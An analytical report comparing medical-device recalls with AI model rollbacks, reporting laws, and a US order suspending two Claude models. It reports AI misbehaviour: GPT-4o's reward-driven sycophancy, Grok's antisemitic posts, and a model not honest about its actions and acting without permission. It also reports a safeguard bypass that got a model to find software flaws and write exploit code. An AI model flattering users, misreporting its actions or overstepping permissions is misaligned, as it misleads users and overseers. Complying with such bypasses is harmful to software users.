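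### Philips: a fault that nobody could see

A patient with a suspected heart rhythm problem may wear a monitor at home that sends recordings to a monitoring center. For one such service, Philips and its subsidiary Braemar use a program called the Monitoring Service Application to process the recordings and route possible problems to cardiology technicians, who report serious ones to the patient's doctor. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), a step called "Secondary Analysis" was inactive from July 2022 to July 2024, so the program failed to route some events to a technician and nobody reviewed them.

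Some of these events met the criteria for alerting a doctor. FDA's public notice, *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, lists atrial fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that can be fatal) among them. FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. Adverse event reports like these do not establish that a missed alert caused the harm.

The first interval was probably long because the fault made patients look healthier than they were. A doctor who received a report with events missing would have seen fewer heart problems and had no reason to complain. To detect the fault, someone at the monitoring center would have had to compare the events that entered the program with those that reached a technician.

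Philips (2025) attributes the discovery to the company's own monitoring after sale and describes the company as "acting fast on post market surveillance signals". It does not give the date of the first signal, so outsiders cannot tell how long Philips took to notice the fault and how long it then took to decide on a recall. The misrouting ended in July 2024, and Philips sent letters to customers about five months later, on December 18. Philips may have found the fault in July and spent those months investigating it, or someone may have restored the missing step for another reason and the company may have worked out the consequences later. The claim to have acted fast is hard to assess without knowing which happened.

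Sources also disagree about when the recall started. In January 2025 MedTech Dive gave the date in FDA's database as November 20, 2024, and Medtech Insight's *Two Deaths Linked To Philips Recall of Heart Monitoring Software* also put the start in November. FDA's database now gives December 18, the date of the letters. Most likely, Philips decided on the correction on November 20 and told its customers four weeks later, and FDA then revised the entry.

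FDA posted its database record on December 23 and announced the recall publicly on January 13, 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025). The announcement listed the recall as Class I, so FDA classified it within 26 days of the letters, but the letters went out about 29 months after the fault began.

It is not clear whether the inactive step used AI. FDA describes the missed events as "algorithm-identified" but does not mention AI in either the recall record or the public notice. The clearance summary for the associated monitor, in a copy published by Innolitics, mentions a "proprietary algorithm" that analyses heart recordings, but that algorithm works in the monitor and may be unrelated to Secondary Analysis. The Philips recall is best treated as a fault in the software around an algorithm, because the algorithm could identify an abnormal rhythm correctly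 without the patient's doctor hearing about it.

FDA gives the cause as "use error", although it can change this until the recall ends. Philips calls the fault a "software configuration issue", so someone presumably chose the wrong setting. A researcher who counted software failures by FDA's cause codes would miss this recall.

The Philips program resembles a hosted AI model more closely than most medical devices do. A single copy served 41,282 customers, according to FDA, and Philips did not have to update anything on their premises. The letters concerned past recordings. Doctors had to log in to a website to see which of their patients had gaps in their results, and could ask Philips to reprocess the recordings. Philips left it to doctors to contact patients, so for a patient the third interval ended only when the doctor had read the letter, checked the list and got in touch.

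### iRhythm: years of complaints

Signs of problems with iRhythm's Zio AT appeared early, and the delay came after that. The Zio AT is the patch monitor whose labeling update was used earlier as an example of a recall. It is also in Hardian Health's *FDA-listed AI/ML-enabled medical devices*, a copy of FDA's list. Two faults could prevent it from alerting a doctor in time, and neither was in the AI.

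The first fault was the transmission limit that the new labeling described. Once a patch reached it, the Zio AT stopped sending data for review, and the patient received no warning. The second fault affected patients whose registration was incomplete. iRhythm's system collected their heart data but held it where nobody could read it. FDA's inspectors found that some reports were held only because billing or insurance details were missing.

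The dates below come from the inspectors' list of observations, FDA (2022), and from the warning letter that followed, FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023). The list is not a final finding by the agency.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | iRhythm knows that incomplete registration makes patients' data unreadable |
| June 2019 | Start of a period in which iRhythm receives 28 complaints of serious episodes missed because of the transmission limit |
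| September 2019 | iRhythm changes an algorithm without seeking new clearance |
| October 25, 2021 | iRhythm learns of two deaths |
| July 25 to August 12, 2022 | FDA inspects the company |
| September 1, 2022 | iRhythm starts a recall |
| September 24 and December 3, 2022 | FDA receives the reports of the two deaths |
| May 25, 2023 | FDA sends the warning letter |

The second interval lasted about three years for the transmission limit and about five for the registration fault. One complaint concerned a patient who died. The doctor had asked for immediate notification of dangerous rhythms but did not hear about the fatal one until eight days later. In another case, a patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the customer complained that the report came a week later.

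iRhythm delayed partly because it did not regard either problem as a fault. It told FDA that the transmission limit was a design limitation, and that it needed the registration details to meet requirements for Medicare billing. FDA rejected both arguments. The design assumed that patients would rarely reach the limit, and complaints showed that they were reaching it more often than that. As for registration, a monitor whose data nobody can read is not doing what it is for. The company's own procedures required it to consider corrective action for a "nonconformance", so calling the problem a limitation had practical consequences.

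The company also failed to treat some automatically generated tickets as complaints, such as those opened when a patient's device had not communicated with the servers for 4 or 24 hours. Staff therefore did not assess whether they had to report these to FDA. After the inspection, iRhythm reviewed 999,328 complaints received since March 2019 and found 13 reportable events, about one in 77,000. FDA thought it had still missed at least two. A company can therefore hold the evidence of a serious fault for years without anyone there putting it together.

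That does not explain the late reports of two deaths, because iRhythm knew about both. FDA received one report 334 days after the company learned of the death and the other after 404 days. The limit is 30 days. FDA received neither report until after its inspectors had visited, so it could not have noticed a pattern in them before then.

The inspectors also found that iRhythm had skipped a health hazard evaluation. The company reused circuit boards from returned devices without always erasing the previous patient's data, which the inspectors said could use up part of the next patient's transmission limit. (iRhythm's later tests indicated that the data used to find abnormal rhythms did not carry over.) The company then did several evaluations, but FDA concluded that it had miscalculated the probability of injury in the evaluation on registration. iRhythm rated the risk as low when the correct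 probability would have made it medium. Companies use these evaluations to decide whether to act on devices already in use, so a miscalculation can delay a recall.

Separately, iRhythm had adjusted the algorithm to improve performance and judged that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. FDA replied that the change could lead the device to miss or misidentify abnormal rhythms, and that the company should have tested it on patient data and applied for a new clearance. FDA does not link the change to any injury. But when a company changes an algorithm without telling the regulator, outsiders don't know to compare complaints from before and after the change.

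iRhythm began the recall just 20 days after the inspection ended, telling doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete. It also filed a correction report on the transmission limit. The public recall record for that month also covers labeling about that limit, so the company may have combined the two corrections. FDA received the report on the registration recall on October 5, almost five weeks after the recall began. The usual deadline is ten working days, but FDA does not criticise the delay in its letter.

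In this recall, customers complained first, the company had the complaints on file, and FDA's inspectors drew the conclusion. That makes it hard to classify under GAO's categories, since either "manufacturer-identified" or "FDA-identified" would leave out much of what happened.

### TruDi: many reports and no established cause

Investigators eventually identified a specific fault in the Philips and iRhythm cases. For TruDi, the navigation system for sinus surgery, they have only the rise in reports described earlier, from eight in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021 to at least 100 since. By November 2025, according to Reuters, the later reports described injuries to at least 10 people. Most of these reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to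 a major artery, and both have sued, claiming that the AI contributed.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought the manufacturer, Acclarent, in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Integra says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits and argues that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it.

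Integra is right that the number of reports cannot settle the question. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. That could be entirely because surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, or entirely because each operation became nine times as likely to lead to a report. MAUDE has no figures on how often devices are used, so its data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a different treatment, lists the same gap among MAUDE's limits, along with underreporting and publicity that prompts extra reports. FDA may also receive several reports of one incident.

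Usage figures alone would not establish a cause, because an increase in the rate per operation could come from another software change, less experienced surgeons or more difficult cases. Acclarent has said that TruDi's AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which may not depend on those functions. To find the cause, investigators would also need to know what TruDi displayed during each operation, whether the AI features were in use, and where the instrument actually was.

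Manufacturers are often the only ones with such records. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, but declined to explain fully what happened in each case. Medtronic may well be correct, but neither the patients nor outside researchers can check its conclusion.

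The same is true of Integra's denial. Public evidence of a link is lacking partly because the reporting system doesn't collect the information needed to find one. The lawsuits may produce more evidence because they give the patients' lawyers access to company documents, although a court order has kept some of that material from the public. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

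Reuters does not mention a recall of TruDi, though there may have been one. A manufacturer that disputes that a fault exists sees nothing to correct, and can remain in the second interval indefinitely. FDA could keep receiving reports for years without anyone knowing whether they were early warnings of a fault or reflected the ordinary complications of difficult surgery.

### Finding faults in a hosted AI model

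The developer of a hosted model can replace it for every user at once and announce the change the same day, so notice can follow the decision very quickly. This control does not make faults easier to find. Philips also controlled the only working copy of its program, and the fault still lasted two years.

Simple counts might catch similar faults in an AI service. If every request is supposed to pass through a safety filter, the developer can compare the number of requests received with the number the filter checked. A gap would reveal an inactive filter even if no user had complained. Users are particularly unlikely to report a missing safeguard, because those who benefit from its absence do not want it restored. Counting will not catch a filter that runs but makes poor decisions, so the developer also has to test the filter regularly with examples whose correct answers are known.

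A developer also has the usage figures that MAUDE lacks. It knows how many requests each version of a model handled, so it can turn complaints into rates and compare versions. It can also randomly assign users to two versions running at the same time, which would remove many of the uncertainties in the TruDi case. Regulators and researchers cannot make these comparisons unless the developer shares the numbers. Like MAUDE, a public register of AI incidents that recorded only complaints would lack usage figures, so the most popular models would probably look the most dangerous.

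The iRhythm case raises the question of when a known limitation becomes a fault. AI developers routinely publish lists of their models' known limitations, and many of the entries are reasonable. A limitation becomes a fault if it affects users more often, or more seriously, than the developer assumed at release. Developers could state the expected frequency in advance, so that they and any regulator could check complaints against it. A deadline for reporting incidents would also need a starting date that someone outside the company can verify, such as the time stamp of the first complaint. Device manufacturers supply that date themselves, and it is missing or invalid in almost one in six reports.

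Open-weight models are harder to monitor because the developer does not see users' requests and may never receive their complaints. The person running a copy may be the only one able to notice a fault, and has no obvious place to report it.

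## Rollbacks that AI developers have carried out themselves

OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within five days of starting its release. This is the best-known case of a developer choosing to roll back a deployed model. OpenAI explained the reversal in two posts. xAI and Anthropic have published comparable accounts of faults in their own chatbots. Those faults lasted between 16 hours and 34 days.

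### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health.

The fault came from training. OpenAI improves a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model towards the answers that score well. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

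Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the update with the old version, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect harm from sycophancy.

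Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped to cause the fault.

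| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| April 25 | OpenAI completes the release |
| April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and late that night changes its system prompt |
| April 28 | OpenAI starts the rollback |
| April 29 | Free users have the earlier version and paying users are due to get it; OpenAI publishes its first post |
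| May 2 | OpenAI publishes its second, longer post |

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI presented the rollback as complete and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The post did not mention the testers' doubts. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that paying users would get the earlier version later in the day. Most of the dates in the table come from the second post.

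Users exposed the fault by complaining publicly that the model's answers were too agreeable, and Altman called ChatGPT "annoying". OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It is hard to tell from this account whether the company would have found the fault as quickly without the public complaints.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model for every conversation, and said this quickly reduced much of the harm. But Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, pointed out that training had put the sycophancy into the model's weights, where new instructions could not simply switch it off. OpenAI therefore restored the previous version, taking about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

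The rollback affected only later answers. Philips had to tell doctors which past heart recordings to check, but neither of OpenAI's posts mentions contacting people who had received bad advice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and some of them may have acted on the answers they got in those five days.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would announce small updates in future. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

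### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acted within a day when its chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic comments on the social network X in July 2025. Anyone on X could see the posts, and they drew immediate condemnation. xAI's first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), credited X's millions of users with helping it to identify problems quickly.

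xAI later traced the behaviour to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, according to the company, the update accidentally reintroduced a set of old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies on X. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Pausing the replies was a restriction, and it gave xAI time to make a repair.

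Other accounts of the cause differ. Czopek (2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*) found that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Musk first said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On July 12 he wrote that he had tried for several hours to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The foundation model is the trained model underneath the chatbot.

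These explanations can all be partly true, since a badly trained model may respond especially badly to a careless instruction. But if the July 4 instructions were responsible, the fault began days before the update that xAI blamed and lasted longer than 16 hours. If the trained model was responsible, removing the old code left part of the fault in place. Outsiders cannot check which explanation is right. Czopek describes four separate incidents involving Grok, and it would be useful to know whether they share a cause.

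### Claude's slower faults

Anthropic took weeks to correct three less obvious bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code, and chose lower-quality responses too often. The bugs were in the systems that run the models, not in the weights, so restoring an older model would probably not have helped.

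The first bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. An earlier bug in Opus 4 and 4.1 had lasted only 56.5 hours, according to Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025).

The month-long bug was hard to notice because it was rare at first. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests initially and later 16% in the worst hour, according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a third-party summary of Anthropic's account. Chatbots' answers vary in quality even when they work properly, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults at first looked like this normal variation.

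In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a critic who relied on Claude for programming complained that users had recognised the decline in Claude's quality weeks before Anthropic acknowledged it. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs and promised to change its internal processes.

Less than six months later, users again noticed a decline in quality that Anthropic's checks had missed. This time the faults were in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces them to three changes in the software around the models. The faults did not affect other companies that used Claude through its programming interface.

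Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering because long pauses made Claude Code appear frozen. In its own tests, less reasoning had led to slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Like iRhythm with its transmission limit, Anthropic knew about the drawback in advance but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

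The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer back to its reasons for an edit. On March 26 Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and some users also appear to have reached their usage limits sooner because the program could reuse less of its earlier work.

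This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time. One test showed that the new instruction reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. This was the fastest of the three corrections, probably because engineers were already looking for a problem.

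Users did much of the investigating. In early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, according to diyhaven858.wasmer.app's *Mystery solved*, a copy of a news report. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March but could not at first separate the complaints from ordinary variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that this was partly because the three changes affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms.

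Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers and promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. It also said that more of its staff would use the public version, and that it would release changes more gradually if they might make Claude less capable.

### Whether models are corrected faster than devices

The table lists the faults in order of duration, using the developers' own dates. It omits one of the three Claude bugs of 2025 because the incident log has no separate dates for it.

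| Fault | Began | Corrected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 7, 2025 | July 8, 2025 | 16 hours |
| Claude Code: length limits | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 days |
| GPT-4o: flattery | April 24, 2025 | April 29, 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude: second bug | August 26, 2025 | September 5, 2025 | 10 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
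| Claude: first bug | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude Code: reduced reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 days |

All of these were much shorter than the two years at Philips or the three to five years at iRhythm. But those two cases are known for their long delays, and the typical 15 months between a device's authorization and its recall includes time when the device may have had no known fault. The figures therefore don't show that AI developers are, say, ten times as fast as device makers.

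Once OpenAI decided to act, it replaced GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. Anthropic had just as much control over Claude, but some of Claude's faults lasted a month, mainly because Anthropic took longer to recognise them and find their causes.

Having many users helps reveal a fault if each of them can recognise it from a single answer, as they could with Grok's praise of Hitler. A slight decline in the quality of computer code is harder to detect because users have to compare many answers and rule out bad luck. Publicity may also have mattered, since Grok's posts embarrassed xAI worldwide and gave it a strong reason to act that evening.

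Some faults would be harder to notice than any of these. Claude Code's users are often professional programmers who can test the results and keep records of their sessions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom usually doesn't have a correct answer to compare with the reply, or hundreds of similar conversations to analyse. People may also welcome some faults, as the users in OpenAI's A/B test did. If GPT-4o had become only a little more flattering, users might not have protested.

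Developers replace their models often, which could limit how long an unnoticed fault lasts. A two-year fault like Philips's would last longer than most frontier models stay in use. But a new model can inherit its predecessor's problems, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* shows with a harmless example. A reward used in training for a "Nerdy" personality had led OpenAI's models to mention goblins and gremlins too often. The company retired that personality in March 2026, and also removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

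OpenAI could measure this habit by counting words, but a slight tendency to recommend the wrong treatment would be much harder to measure. Filters and other software around the model can also stay in use when the model changes, so a fault in them can persist after a new release. A hard-to-detect fault in an AI service could therefore last as long as the Philips one. The longest fault in the table lasted 34 days, but the table includes only faults that someone found.

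Exposure depends on the number of users as well as on how long a fault lasts. The affected Philips program had 41,282 customers, whereas ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the faulty update. A fault in a popular model can reach more people in an afternoon than a fault in a specialised device does in years, though most of those people may suffer no harm.

### Rollbacks the public does not see

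Nobody knows how often AI developers roll back their models. The known cases are those that developers chose to disclose, usually after users had complained in public. If a company reverses an update before anyone notices a problem, it has little reason to announce the reversal. Anthropic says in its 2025 postmortem, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, that it doesn't typically share this level of technical detail about its infrastructure.

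This makes the available cases a biased sample. They probably include too many faults that users could see and too few that a developer's own monitoring caught, so they don't show that users find most faults. The sample also favours companies that publish detailed explanations. Anthropic accounts for five of the seven rows in the table, which may reflect its openness as much as its reliability.

OpenAI's rollback rate cannot be calculated without a list of all its releases and reversals, which no developer publishes and no regulator collects. In its second post, OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and it described the rollback of one. One in five is not the rate for all of OpenAI's updates, because GPT-4o is the subject of the post only because a rollback occurred, and the five exclude minor updates and any changes to other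 models.

Such a register would also need to define a rollback. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes companies removing AI features within days of launch in the summer of 2026. One example may be the Instagram feature that Meta removed that July after criticism over privacy (Lacsina, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*). A developer can remove a feature that works as intended because people object to it. The FDA separates recalls from market withdrawals for a similar reason, and a register that mixed faulty products with unpopular ones would be hard to interpret.

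### What developers must now report

Three recent laws require some developers to report serious incidents to governments. Whether the laws let governments order a withdrawal is a separate question. The table shows the status of each law as of December 2026.

| Law | Status | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
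| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | Duty in force since August 2, 2025; the European Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" |

A voluntary EU code of practice gives more specific deadlines for an initial report. A developer that follows it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to recognise a fault can still report on time, just as a device maker can.

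SB 53 is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries from unauthorized access to a model's weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has written an incident response plan to match the Californian and European rules, and that its definition of systemic risk uses similar thresholds.

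Based on what the developers have disclosed, none of the cases above would clearly have required a report under these rules. A drop in the quality of a model's code would not count as a catastrophe. The GPT-4o update might have qualified under the EU definition if OpenAI had learned that it seriously damaged someone's mental health, but the update came before the reporting duty took effect. Grok's posts might have raised a question about fundamental rights, but they also appeared before the duty took effect, by a few weeks.

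The device rules are broader than the AI laws because they also cover some malfunctions that have hurt nobody and corrections that reduce a health risk. The AI laws impose no general duty to report a rollback, so a developer that discovered a dangerous fault and restored an earlier version before anyone was hurt would usually not have to file a report.

The public will also see little of what developers do file in California. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. The summary should help show how many severe incidents occur, but researchers will not be able to calculate from it how often a particular developer's updates go wrong. For that, they would need a record of the developer's rollbacks and the number of its releases.

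### Stopping a model before release

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Wall Street Journal's account in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model had become worse in two areas: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools that might be unsafe.

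The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback to let problems such as deception block a launch. The company gave up a planned product because of behaviour it found in testing, whereas in 2025 it had released an update despite its testers' unease.

Shelving a model before release is still much easier than withdrawing a deployed one, because no customer's product depends on it, no cloud company is reselling it, and no users have become attached to it. The developer loses money and time, but the models already in service are unaffected. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic made a broader decision of the same kind in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

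An unreleased model can still do harm if the developer's own staff use it. Jain acknowledged this, saying that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe both inside the company and after release. Medical devices offer little guidance here because a scanner is not used on patients until it leaves the factory, while a developer can use an AI model to write code and operate computers before the public knows it exists.

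## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

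Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

### From release to return

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The times of the phone call and the shutdown come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). All times are US Eastern.

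| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon tells US officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
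| June 26 | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

In some accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the 90-minute deadline came from the written order. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. In the Axios timeline, the deadline came in the 1 p.m. call, and the letter arrived more than four hours later. The letter gave no grace period, and Anthropic carried out the order in under five hours.

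### What Amazon reported

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software weaknesses. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, reports that Amazon told Anthropic first and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with US officials.

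It is unclear who started that conversation. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. The Financial Times was told that Jassy's concerns were about frontier models in general, not Anthropic's in particular. Amazon has said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share the details.

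At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which does not name them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that these companies had also found a workaround.

People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days before the order. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and that nobody found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials may have taken these tests as a promise that the safeguards would hold, although Anthropic had said at launch that they would not be perfect.

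### Two accounts of June 12

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on June 13. He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks as saying that the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

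Unnamed officials told Politico much the same. One said the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Another said officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

Anthropic described the flaw as narrow. It said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without any bypass. A person close to the company told Politico that nobody had asked Anthropic to work with the government, and that there was only a 90-minute deadline "with no details on the actual threat". A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

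The two accounts of the alleged refusal are closer than they sound. Politico reports that Amodei joined three calls, defended the safeguards, asked for more time and information, and did not commit to pulling the model. Officials who thought the danger was immediate saw that as a refusal, but Anthropic could equally see it as a request for evidence. Security experts told the Financial Times that a repair would take weeks, so the company could not have fixed the flaw that afternoon and was in practice being asked to withdraw the model.

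The disagreement over severity is harder to resolve. On June 30 Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same weaknesses as Fable 5. All eight models it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, which its June 12 statement had not mentioned. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified.

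These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples required no unusual ability. They are weaker evidence about what else a determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the cyber abilities that set Mythos apart, whereas Fox Business reports that it gave access to all of them. These claims contradict each other, and the public can't check them against Amazon's report or the government's analysis because neither is public.

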